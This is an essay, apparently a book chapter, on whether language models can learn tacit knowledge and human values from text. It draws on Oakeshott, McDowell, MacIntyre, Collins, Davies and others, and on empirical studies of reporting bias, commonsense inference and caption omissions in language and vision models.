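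The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge from practical knowledge. Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics* that Oakeshott thought people could learn technical knowledge from a book or a correspondence course, but could acquire practical knowledge only through continuous contact with someone who was always practising it. According to an essay in VoegelinView, his conclusions resemble Ryle's, since both sometimes treat practical knowledge as coming before explicit knowledge.

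Oakeshott criticized the Rationalist, who believes that nothing counts as knowledge unless someone can put it into words. Partisan Review (1957) quotes him calling this figure "the man of the book". *Rationalism in Education* (2015) reprints a passage in which Oakeshott complains that technical schools are replacing apprenticeship, in which a pupil works beside a master and picks up what the master can't teach.

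A model trained only on text would have had the kind of education Oakeshott distrusted. But his account leaves open why an apprentice learns from contact with a master. An apprentice cook sees thousands of dishes, including failures, and hears "not yet" as she reaches for the pan. Text could in principle supply some of what she needs if that is a large number of cases with corrections, but not if it is the heat of the pan and the master's presence.

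### McDowell's case against a rulebook for virtue

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) develops Aristotle's view through the example of kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. She needn't have the word "kindness" or think of what she does as anything more than the thing to do.

A rule such as "avoid hurting people's feelings" does not fully describe how a kind person acts. Sometimes an action will upset one person and is still right, because somebody else has a right to it. To be truly kind, she must recognise when fairness matters more, and other situations will require courage or honesty. McDowell concludes that no code could capture this ability. However subtle the code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to its own author, even though the author had not changed their mind.

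McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a rule, nothing makes the kind person's judgments consistent. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. He thinks he is carrying on as before. His earlier answers fitted the rule, but they also fitted whatever he was doing instead. Even in arithmetic, people rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and they rely on it more obviously when they judge what is kind.

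McDowell also describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Anyone could write down that friends matter and that parties are fun, but a code can't rank such concerns in advance for every situation. A wise person sees that the friend's distress is what matters here. McDowell says that, for a brave person, other considerations can silence a danger rather than outweigh it, so that it gives them no reason to run away.

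This is a problem for the simple sum of weighted goods used earlier to separate absent from underweighted values. If a consideration can count heavily on one occasion and not at all on another, its weight has to depend on the situation $s$:

$$U(s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, x_i$$

McDowell's claim about codes implies at least that nobody could write out the functions $w_i(s)$, though he would probably object to describing this as weighing at all. A value learner that gave family dinners one fixed weight would sometimes be wrong, even if the weight was right on average. For example, it might protect tonight's dinner when one of the children needs a lift to hospital.

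Weaker rules are easier to defend. The rule "There is always some reason to keep a promise" may have no exceptions, because it leaves open when another reason outweighs that one. A list of such rules could fairly summarize what matters, but readers would still have to make the hardest judgments themselves.

McDowell thinks that people can teach virtue. A pupil sees or hears what to do in a few cases, with some talk about why, and then goes on to new cases without further advice. McDowell finds this remarkable, and thinks it works only because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life.

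### Chess and the goods inside a practice

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers a reason outsiders may misunderstand what people value in an activity. He uses "practice" to mean a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Chess, farming, and making and sustaining family life are practices, but planting turnips is not.

In MacIntyre's main example, an adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who would rather have sweets. The adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth if he wins. As long as the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find new reasons to play, in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. If he cheated then, he would only be depriving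 himself of what he was playing for.

Sweets, money and prestige are external goods, which the child could get in other ways. The child can get the goods internal to chess only by playing chess or a very similar game. MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice can't judge its internal goods.

Suppose an assistant has learned only that the boy plays every week and likes to win. It might whisper the best move to him each turn. He would win more games and sweets, but he would lose what had come to make the game worth playing.

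Someone who doesn't play chess could still avoid this mistake. They may be unable to tell a beautiful combination from an ordinary one, but they could learn from a player's memoir, or from one annoyed remark by the boy, that whispered moves spoil the game. That may be enough for a value learner whose purpose is to protect what other people value. Practices whose members write less are a harder problem. Chess players publish their games with notes on why each move was good or bad, but hardly anyone writes notes like these about a family dinner.

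### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge according to why nobody has made it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of the relations between people, who may be keeping a secret, not realise what a listener lacks, or not yet know that something matters. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a connecting wire short. People generally understood only later that the wire's length was crucial.

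Writing can convey any particular piece of relational knowledge once somebody notices it. A host could tell a new son-in-law in one sentence that nobody mentions Uncle Peter at dinner. But writing will never cover all of it, because people keep developing habits that nobody has described yet.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle. Engineers can write down the physics and even build a machine that balances. According to Chuma and colleagues, Collins counts this as one way of making the knowledge explicit. More writing could convey the principles of cycling, but a reader would still be unable to balance on the first try. Whether words can convey what bodily experiences are like is a separate question.

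Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by living and talking with its members. Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver's pause means "go ahead", which differs between cities. A dinner guest similarly has to judge how long to stay after the meal. Collins doesn't expect anyone to make this kind of knowledge fully explicit in the foreseeable future. People could write down many of the conventions, but the descriptions would go out of date, and readers would still have to judge when a convention applied. Much of what people know about living well with others seems to be collective tacit knowledge.

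### Can skilled people say what they know?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) rejects Ryle's distinction altogether. They note that "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has much the same grammar as "Hannah knows where to find a bicycle", which plainly reports knowledge of a fact. On their account, Hannah knows how to ride if there is some way $w$ of riding such that

$$\text{Hannah knows that } w \text{ is a way for her to ride a bicycle.}$$

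She must also grasp $w$ in a practical way, which takes more than watching a cyclist and thinking "I could ride like that." In a later lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, which shares part of its title with Ryle's, Snowdon also questions whether there are two types of knowledge.

Stanley and Williamson escape Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consider a fact before using it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that this opens the door, usually without saying so to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* defends Ryle by pointing out that his regress was about consulting recipes and other instructions to guide action. Read that way, the argument succeeds against its target but doesn't refute Stanley and Williamson.

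Their view is less encouraging for a system that learns from text than it seems, because even if all know-how is knowledge of facts, some of those facts may be nearly useless in print. The fact Hannah knows is about a way of riding that she grasps by riding. Somebody could print "this is a way for Hannah to ride a bicycle" under a photograph, and a reader would believe it and learn almost nothing about how to ride.

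Julia Annas makes a more encouraging case in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). She compares virtue to practical skill, which she distinguishes from a knack. An apprentice electrician who only copied his teacher's wiring wouldn't know how to wire a house with a different layout. He needs to ask why the wires go where they do, and a skilled teacher can tell him. Annas thinks that people learning to be virtuous need reasons too, and that good people can give them.

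Annas and McDowell disagree less than they first appear to, because someone can explain particular cases without having a general rule. An electrician can explain every wire in one house without giving rules for wiring all houses. The parent at dinner might say, when pressed, that her son had just had a message from his girlfriend, which explains how she acted that night without giving a rule for the next week. But if thousands of people write down such explanations, a corpus will contain many cases with reasons attached, much like what McDowell's pupil gets from a teacher.

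### From rules to examples

Texts can convey more than explicit rules, so something nobody can state as rules might still be learnable from texts. Grammar is a clear example. English speakers say "a lovely little old table" and never "an old little lovely table", though few could state the principle. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, reports fairly robust evidence that language models represent grammatical rules. Developers did not have to write those rules out, because the models could learn from sentences that followed the rules without mentioning them.

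Expert judgment in board games can also pass through written records. Chuma and colleagues describe how AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, learned partly from records of experts' games. Its trained networks evaluate positions without giving reasons, and nobody could write those evaluations down as heuristics.

A trained network raises an awkward question for McDowell. It computes its answer with a fixed procedure,

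$$a = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is a description of the situation, $a$ is the judgment and $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, of which there may be billions. Strictly speaking, this is a finite code applied mechanically. If McDowell is right about every code, the network will sometimes give answers that strike thoughtful people as wrong. That is very likely true, but it doesn't mean that the network will do worse than the people it learned from, who also misjudge things. Nobody could read its numbers as principles, either, so it does not show that a person could have written the rulebook.

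Tact is harder to learn from records than grammar or Go. Every English sentence is an example of English grammar, and the record of a Go game includes every move, even the dull ones. But tact appears in a text only when somebody reports it, and people are less likely to report that someone tactfully avoided mentioning an exam than that someone asked about it clumsily and made the other person cry.

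AlphaGo could also play against itself and use the rules of Go to determine who had won, but there is no such exact test for whether a dinner went well. And a learner can match all the examples it was given and still continue differently from its teachers, as Wittgenstein's pupil did after 1000. A language model is trained on text about human lives but hasn't lived one, so it might judge which cases are similar differently than people do, in places that no one has checked.

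These difficulties concern which examples reach the corpus and whether the learner generalises from them as people would, and none arises because wise people lack rules. Researchers therefore need experiments to study them. They can measure, for instance, how much better a model trained on people's choices predicts those choices than a model limited to the criteria people state.

### Collins and Thorne on what models can't overhear

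Collins and Thorne think language models miss something more basic, the conversation in which experts form their judgments. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one physicist praised its clear text and figures. The group still chose to ignore it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and it read like a typical cranky attack on relativity.

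Collins and Thorne classify almost all of these judgments as tacit, and say that physicists acquire them largely by talking within small groups that models can't join. The reasons can be tacit even though the paper lists them in a table, because the table doesn't specify how much self-citation is too much. Collins and Thorne admit that their own article, which cites Collins repeatedly, might fail a strict test.

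They accept that models could reach similar judgments from written sources, because mainstream physics pays little attention to fringe journals. They object that a model relying on how much attention an idea receives would also dismiss every radical new idea. For settled questions, the written record seems to be enough. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), ChatGPT 5.1 gave much the same answers about gravitational waves as experts did. A system based on ten fringe papers gave fringe answers, and the study's non-physicist authors could not have told the two sets of answers apart without help. Someone choosing between two books on raising children may have the same difficulty.

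Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment that, perhaps by accident, concerns values. It adapts the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks a box, hoping for the car. The host then opens another box, shows a goat and offers a switch to the remaining box. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

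All 20 language models advised switching. The ten people who gave usable explanations all said that a survivor might prefer the goat, for milk or meat. A contestant who wants the goat should keep the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, or ask for the opened box. At least two people got the odds wrong but still noticed that the prizes might have changed in value.

The comparison between people and models was not entirely even. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and left out four. Two of those gave no reasons and could have come from people who never thought about the goat, and the other two disputed the original puzzle. Collins and Thorne had also just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, which may have suggested that the new version had a twist. The models didn't mention the goat's value unprompted, but this doesn't show that they hadn't learned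 it.

Collins and Thorne call another possible explanation overshadowing. The standard puzzle may appear so often in a model's training text that the model repeats the standard answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4o gave a 50 per cent chance that a cat was alive, although the cat in the question was already dead when it went into the box. In that case the error comes from too much text about a famous puzzle and has little to do with lack of access to conversation.

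The tests date from April 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon pass, because people would write about the puzzle or developers would insert the answer by hand. This makes their theory hard to refute with any published test, since they can attribute success to human writing. New puzzles that nobody has discussed would be a fairer test. Collins tried something close to this with a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would reveal where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne say they are still puzzled by how it did so.

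They allow that a model might one day learn from speech by listening in on a group of experts, though they think it would need exposure in a sensible order, as a student has. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and says he still lacks what an apprenticeship in physics as a whole would have given him.

### Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, but uses a definition that the philosopher Martin Davies proposed in 1990. Davies was looking for something between a rule that a system stores explicitly and a rule that its behaviour merely happens to fit. He set three conditions:

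- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity:** inputs that share a pattern of meaning lead to their outputs through a common internal cause.
- **Syntactic structure:** those inputs share an internal property that brings the common cause into play.

Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris". It may have tacit knowledge of where the tower is if a single component produces both answers, but not if it has memorised each sentence separately.

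Davies himself denied that typical neural networks could meet the third condition. They represent the coffee in "drinking coffee" slightly differently from the coffee in "a cup of coffee", so no identical property triggers the common cause. Budding replies that similar representations are enough. Modern language models place words with related meanings close together, which can lead them to process related inputs in the same way.

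The main evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed stored facts in an early language model. After they edited it to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, its answers to differently worded questions about the tower changed too, and it described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Most unrelated answers stayed the same. We would expect this if the model's sentences about the tower's location shared a cause. But the edits sometimes failed to change related answers or affected other facts, and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. Budding therefore calls the evidence preliminary.

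Budding and Collins could both be right, because they mean different things by "tacit". Budding uses Davies's sense, in which a model can have tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even though any guidebook states it. Collins means judgments that people learn from one another and that no guidebook fully states. A model's answers about tact could share an internal cause, and the model could still have learned only a crude version of tact from the occasions when people wrote about it.

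Davies's test could still be useful for studying values. Researchers could find the component that leads a model to advise a parent against asking about the exam, alter it, and see whether the model's advice about a friend's job interview or a colleague's divorce also changed. If only the exam advice changed, the model had probably learned something specific to exams. If all three changed while its advice about train times stayed the same, the model would have something closer to a general grasp of when not to ask. Researchers would still have to compare its advice with the judgment of people who know the families involved.

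## Whether language models infer what texts leave unsaid

A woman writes to her sister that she left a party at nine "but nobody minded". She would have no reason to add this unless somebody might have minded, so a stranger reading the letter can infer that leaving a party at nine might bother people, even though the letter never says so. Many omissions leave similar clues. A model that learned from enough of them could form a fair picture of ordinary life from texts that seldom describe it, and reporting bias would do less harm than word counts suggest.

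The earlier complaints about two sore legs and two days without sleep both contain presuppositions, which are things a sentence takes for granted. Words such as "but" and "yet" often signal that something expected didn't happen. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, discuss the example of Sally, who crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt. A reader can infer that such crashes usually hurt people. Denials also hint at what people expect, because people rarely deny what nobody would have believed. For example, a host who says the dog doesn't bite is answering a worry about dogs in general.

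These clues show what writers expect their readers to think, and the readers may be wrong. A leaflet denying that a vaccine contains microchips is good evidence that some people believe it does, but not that they are right. This is less of a problem for learning values, because people are often roughly right about what others object to.

### Learning sizes from verbs

Hardly anyone writes that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it. But people do write things like "Tyler entered his house", and Tyler could not enter something smaller than himself. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, built a program that used such clues to compare objects by size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed. It estimated how pairs of objects compare and, at the same time, what verbs imply about the things they connect. For "throw" and size, it estimated

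$$P(\text{“}x \text{ threw } y\text{”} \Rightarrow x \text{ is bigger than } y)$$

The program used phrase counts from a large collection of books to identify which objects often occur with which verbs. If people often throw basketballs, it linked its comparison of people and basketballs with its comparison of throwers and things thrown, and pushed both towards the same answer. Learning that people are bigger than basketballs made it more likely to infer that throwers are bigger than what they throw, which it could then apply to hats and stones. Its answers for similar verbs also influenced each other, as did its answers for similar objects.

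Text alone was not enough to start this process, so the program also received a small share of crowd workers' judgements about 3,656 pairs of objects and 813 verb patterns. It then correctly predicted 70 per cent of the remaining test answers about objects and 75 per cent of those about verbs. A simpler program based on word similarity got 66 per cent of each. The first program did better than the simpler one when it had a fifth of the human answers about verbs to help predict objects, or a fifth of those about objects to help predict verbs, but not when it had only a twentieth.

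Some of its mistakes came from verbs with several meanings. Someone who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but someone who catches a baseball is slower than the ball. The program also answered only "more", "less" or "about the same". A reader can't tell from "Tyler entered his house" whether the house has two rooms or twenty.

### Early language models exaggerated rare events

Language models can pick up such patterns without anyone listing verbs for them. Shwartz and Choi tested whether this had freed three early ones, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from reporting bias. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo various things in a lifetime, from breathing to being murdered. They then compared the real shares with the models' scores for verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___". Their measure of the mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, usually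 written as

$$D = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

where $p_a$ is the real share of action $a$ and $q_a$ is the estimated share. It is zero when the two match. Raw counts of web phrases scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77, so all three models were further from real life than simple counting was.

The models improved on the counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse on breathing and thinking. Much of their error came from overestimating rare events. BERT's most likely verb for "The person is ___" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT overestimated dying because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the web, exaggerated murders and arrests. When the researchers had models continue a story in which a man turns on a tap, one wrote that the water ran in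 a steady stream and another wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

Shwartz and Choi also tried to use disconfirmed expectations. A girl who finds a bug in her cereal would normally lose her appetite, so "yet somehow she did not lose her appetite" should sound like a natural continuation. Adding such sentences to a multiple-choice test of causes and effects made four of five models less accurate. The models associated onions with watering eyes but failed to account for the word "not". They could therefore rate as plausible a story in which a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water.

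The frequency test is weaker evidence against language models than it appears. A model that predicts text perfectly should complete "The person is ___" with whatever people write there, and people write a lot about killing. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the general point that a model's word probabilities match the probabilities of events only if the text is unbiased. When a model is answering a question, its probabilities instead reflect which answer would be best. BERT could in principle have represented that people breathe far more often than they die and still have filled the gap with "killed". A fair test has to ask about the world in wording that makes the true answer the likely continuation.

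### Larger models and the colour of bananas

Tests of colour come closer to this, because a test sentence can be about what most bananas look like. For *The World of an Octopus*, people rated how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colours. In Google's collection of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers named the colour of objects with one typical colour about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for things like shirts that can be any colour. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often with each object in books was right 43.9 per cent of the time, and the best text-only model was right 42.9 per cent of the time.

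Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger models, also trained on text alone. Given five worked examples, the largest version of GPT-3 got 82.3 per cent of the one-colour objects right, and Google's PaLM got 80.8 per cent. Of ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, only one was a clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red. The others involved ambiguous questions or faults in the dataset. From the smallest version of PaLM to the largest, agreement with people's judgments rose while agreement with phrase counts fell slightly. We would expect this if the larger models had learned what colour bananas usually are, and not just how often people write "green banana".

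Across all 521 objects, the best score was only 64.9 per cent. Many of the objects have several typical colours, so there is less agreement about the right answer. Without worked examples, PaLM scored only 53 per cent on one-colour objects. The examples can hardly have taught it the colours of hundreds of other objects, so it must already have represented many colours that it did not output without them.

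How the models learned the colours is less clear. Liu and colleagues point out that some longer passages may state an object's typical colour in ways that counts of two- or three-word sequences miss. The models may also have learned that people use "most" when describing what is typical and leave it out when mentioning an exception. In either case, the information was in the corpus, and the larger models were better at extracting it.

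### Impossible events and unlikely ones

An account of what people value depends more on what usually happens between people than on the colour of fruit. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested whether models know which events are plausible, using pairs of sentences that swap who did what to whom. The less plausible sentence in each pair was either impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", or only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny". Five models gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs with an impossible sentence, but in only 74 to 84 per cent of pairs with an unlikely one. The figures for people were 100 and 95 per cent.

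Larger models did steadily better on unlikely events, though even one with 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did worse than people. Unlikely events are also harder to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's plausibility ratings for the two sentences in a pair differed by 0.38 on average when one described an unlikely event, and by 0.78 when one described an impossible event.

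Later results depend on whether researchers test a model's predictions or its internal representations. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 models trained only to continue text and found that their predictions did not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found a direction in models' internal representations that runs from improbable events to probable ones, and a sentence's position along it correlated with people's judgments of how likely the event was. A model may therefore represent what is normal better than its word predictions suggest. Most questions about how people treat each other are about how likely something is, such as whether a guest who leaves straight after pudding will seem rude.

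### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues' caption-writing experiment showed that people supply missing details when asked. They also studied how such omissions affect models that learn from pictures and text, focusing on four things that captions tend to leave out: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what comes before or after. For example, someone who posts a picture of a boy throwing a ball has little reason to add that the ball will fall.

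They searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, for words such as "under", "seven", "not" and "before". They then checked samples by hand, because "under" does not always describe position, as in "jeans under $25". They tested models by giving them pictures and asking them to choose the right caption or, in some cases, state a number. The table shows the estimated share of LAION captions with each kind of information, followed by the percentage of right answers. The human benchmark was 100 per cent on every test.

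| | Position | Number | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of LAION captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

OpenCLIP learned from LAION by matching pictures to their captions. It did much worse than guessing on questions about negation because it ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions in each question denied something visible in the picture, so a model that reads "a cup that is not red" as "a red cup" will tend to choose a wrong answer.

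Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. More computing power did not improve performance on position or time, and it improved negation very little. Counting improved, but matching human performance would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall. Scores for position, number and time fell, while the score for negation rose from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent, which is still below chance.

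The evidence against scale is weaker for models that write text about pictures. LLaVA-1.5 improved from 37.6 to 61.7 per cent on position when its developers nearly doubled its size, although its other scores barely changed. The commercial models did well on everything except negation. Their makers don't disclose the training data, so we can't tell how much of this came from scale and how much from data collected to teach these skills. But Qwen2-VL, with seven billion parameters, got 98.3 per cent on position, which suggests that a model doesn't need to be huge to do well. The commercial models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

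### Asking for the missing information

Instructions to caption writers affected some kinds of detail but not others. The makers of two training collections, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, had asked for the number and position of objects. When Kamath and colleagues gave those instructions to paid caption writers, 38 and 43 per cent of captions included a count, compared with 23 per cent under the COCO instructions, which didn't ask for one. Mentions of position also became more common but, as the earlier figures showed, mentions of time did not.

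A language model can write captions too, but it may have the same blind spots. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text. Its instructions required counts and positions, and it often included them, but many were wrong. For example, it put things on the left that were on the right.

It is less certain that better instructions lead to better models. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough captions to train one, so they mixed 9,000 counting questions from an existing dataset with ordinary data. Counting made up 39 per cent of the examples, the same share that their own instructions had produced. After further training on this mixture, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.4 per cent on counting, compared with 50.7 per cent after the same amount of ordinary data and 49.8 per cent before. The gain is small, and they did not repeat the experiment for negation, position or time.

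### Why colour is easier

Kamath and colleagues argue that models that see pictures can learn colours because colour combines with objects in a simple way. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same black, and the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions. A model can learn what yellow looks like from taxis and lemons, and what a banana looks like from any picture of one, so it can learn that bananas are yellow without anyone writing "yellow banana".

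"Before" doesn't combine like this, because the hour before a football match looks nothing like the hour before an exam. An absent parrot leaves no trace in the picture. Training may also do little to make a model use the captions that mention such things, even though just 0.1 per cent of LAION is about two million captions. If only one picture in a group shows a dog and a cat, OpenCLIP can match it to "a dog left of a cat" without learning what "left" means.

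This explanation doesn't cover Liu and colleagues' text-only models, which had no pictures of taxis. But it suggests that a learner can work out an unstated fact if the fact's parts often appear in other combinations, as with Forbes and Choi's verbs. A learner has more trouble when the fact is about something missing, or when the same word looks different in every situation.

Unhurried company has both problems. It consists largely of things that don't happen, such as people looking at the clock or having to be somewhere afterwards, so a photograph of four people at a table could show an unhurried evening or the ten minutes before a taxi arrives. Unhurried company also looks different in a pub, on a walk and beside a hospital bed.

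### Having a fact and using it

In some other recent failures, the model can state the fact left unsaid but doesn't apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on everyday problems with an unmentioned requirement. For example, someone who walks to a car wash because it is close by will arrive without the car. Many models focused on irrelevant details, such as numbers, and overlooked the requirement. They did this more often when the problem contained more numbers. When the researchers removed the original framing from cases where a model had gone along with a misleading task, the model could often supply the missing common sense. Some models went along with the task even though they had recognised that it was misleading.

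In the terms used earlier, the fact was unprompted rather than absent. People may do something similar when a question mentions only distances, but the abstract gives no human scores for comparison. Still, an assistant that plans someone's week gets many requests that give times and prices, and few that mention whom the person hopes to see.

### From facts to values

Suppose a model comes across the following remarks, invented here but of a familiar kind, in letters, novels and forum posts:

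- "Sorry I had to dash off."
- "We hardly got to talk."
- "He kept his coat on the whole time."
- "Stay, there's no rush."

None of them states that people value unhurried company, but a model could infer it much as Forbes and Choi's program inferred sizes. "X apologised to Y for Z" usually implies that X thinks Y would have preferred otherwise. One apology for leaving early proves little, since the guest may only have wanted to be polite to the cook, but comparing many situations can rule out some explanations. Guests apologise for leaving a friend's table early, but dentists don't apologise when an appointment ends early, and colleagues are usually glad when a meeting does, so people don't simply want everything to last longer. And if a host complains after a four-hour party that she hardly got to talk to anyone, she must have wanted something besides length.

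Writing also shows the limits of the value people place on unhurried company. People complain about guests who wouldn't leave, and "I mustn't keep you" may be a kindness or a hint. Apologies can be mere ritual, but even a ritual is evidence of what a community thinks people may mind. A model that used all of this could learn that many people value such company, when they want it, and what spoils it. The evidence on unstated facts gives me no reason to think a large model would fail at this part.

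How much people value it is another matter. The number of complaints in a corpus depends on

$$C = N \times q \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of visits, $q$ is the share that are hurried and $r$ is the chance that someone writes a complaint about a hurried visit. Imagine two towns with 10,000 visits each. In one, 5 per cent of visits are hurried and people complain in writing about 8 per cent of those. In the other, 40 per cent are hurried and people complain about 1 per cent. Both produce 40 complaints. People in the second town may care less about company, or they may care just as much but have stopped expecting their visitors to stay.

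Diaries could help to estimate $N$ and $q$, but $r$ would still combine how much people mind with how surprised they are and whether complaining would be rude. The wording of a complaint doesn't reliably show how much someone minds either, since people say they are "gutted" about a missed lunch and "a bit sad" about a divorce. Likewise, Forbes and Choi's program could infer from a verb which thing was bigger, but not by how much.

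Some writing indicates roughly how much people value things. If a man mentions that he turned down £90 of overtime to have Sunday lunch with his mother, the lunch was probably worth more to him than the £90. It was probably worth less than that to a woman who took the overtime and missed lunch, unless she needed the money for rent. A model could use thousands of such remarks to set rough limits on how much people value a lunch. This is the best reason for optimism about learning from text how much weight people give to different values.

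However, people are more likely to write about a sacrifice if it is striking. A family newsletter might mention the son who flew home from Australia for lunch, but not the one who takes a slower train every week so that he can stay for coffee. People also rarely record that they skipped a visit because it was raining. A model trained on such texts would miss many small sacrifices, which suggest that people value company in ordinary life, and many excuses, which suggest that they sometimes value it very little. It is hard to say which omission matters more, so we don't know whether the model would overestimate or underestimate how much people value company.

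Studies of daily routines have found a similar gap between knowing what people do and how much of it they do. In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026), language models simulated ordinary days for different groups of people. Without time-use data, the models could choose actions that made sense for someone who was hungry or tired, but the simulated pattern of activities through the day had an average correlation of 0.528 with the real one. With the data, the correlation rose to 0.912.

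A model that matches a group's overall behavior may still get individuals wrong. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 11 cameras in a shared office over a working week, and had a language model simulate the days of the five people who appeared most. Giving the model statistics about which activities tend to follow which, and at what times, brought its simulations closest to the real mix of activities. But it also broke the days into too many short pieces and made each person's days too alike.

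Both studies measured time, which is a poor proxy for value, and five office workers are a very small sample. But individual differences are likely to be a bigger problem for values. Nearly all ripe bananas are yellow, so the same answer is right for everyone. People differ much more in how long they want a visitor to stay, and the same person may want two hours on Sunday and ten minutes on Monday.

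Weights also have meaning only relative to each other. In the model of time use that Qi and colleagues fitted to diaries, doubling every weight would leave the best division of the day unchanged. A system can learn how much a mother values her son's company only by learning what she would give up for it. It might correctly tell the son that she would like him to stay longer, but be unable to predict whether she would rather he stayed or left in time to fix her boiler.

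## Whether bodily and sensory goods can be learned from words

A mother who would like her son to stay longer may also want a hug at the door, the smell of a roast in the oven and a chance to sit down after a day on her feet. These are bodily goods, meaning that they consist in or depend on sensation, movement or physical contact. Harry Collins's cycling example showed that someone can read all about balance and still fall off a bicycle. But a value learner only has to estimate how much a hug is worth to the people who want one, and it is less obvious that this requires a body.

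### What a value learner would need

A system that has read a lot about hot baths might be able to predict how people would rate one for warmth or pleasure. It might also bring up baths without being asked when someone is choosing between two flats. Neither ability is the same as having the sensation of a hot bath, and there is no agreed way to test whether a language model has sensations at all.

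In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that there are facts beyond the physical ones, though he later changed his mind.

The important question for a value learner is how much Mary could do before she left the room. She could know that people pay extra for a view of the sunset, and that painters who lose their colour vision grieve for it. If a friend asked her to choose paint for a kitchen, she could use this knowledge to choose well.

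Philosophers disagree about what Mary gains when she leaves. Some hold that she learns an old fact in a new way, and others that she becomes acquainted with red, as one does with a person. On either view, she need not get better at predicting other people's preferences. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Their view poses a bigger problem for a system without sensations, because imagination helps people predict things they have never read about. Someone who has been seasick can guess that the smell of frying would make it worse. A system that can't imagine seasickness can guess this only if someone has reported that case or one close enough to it.

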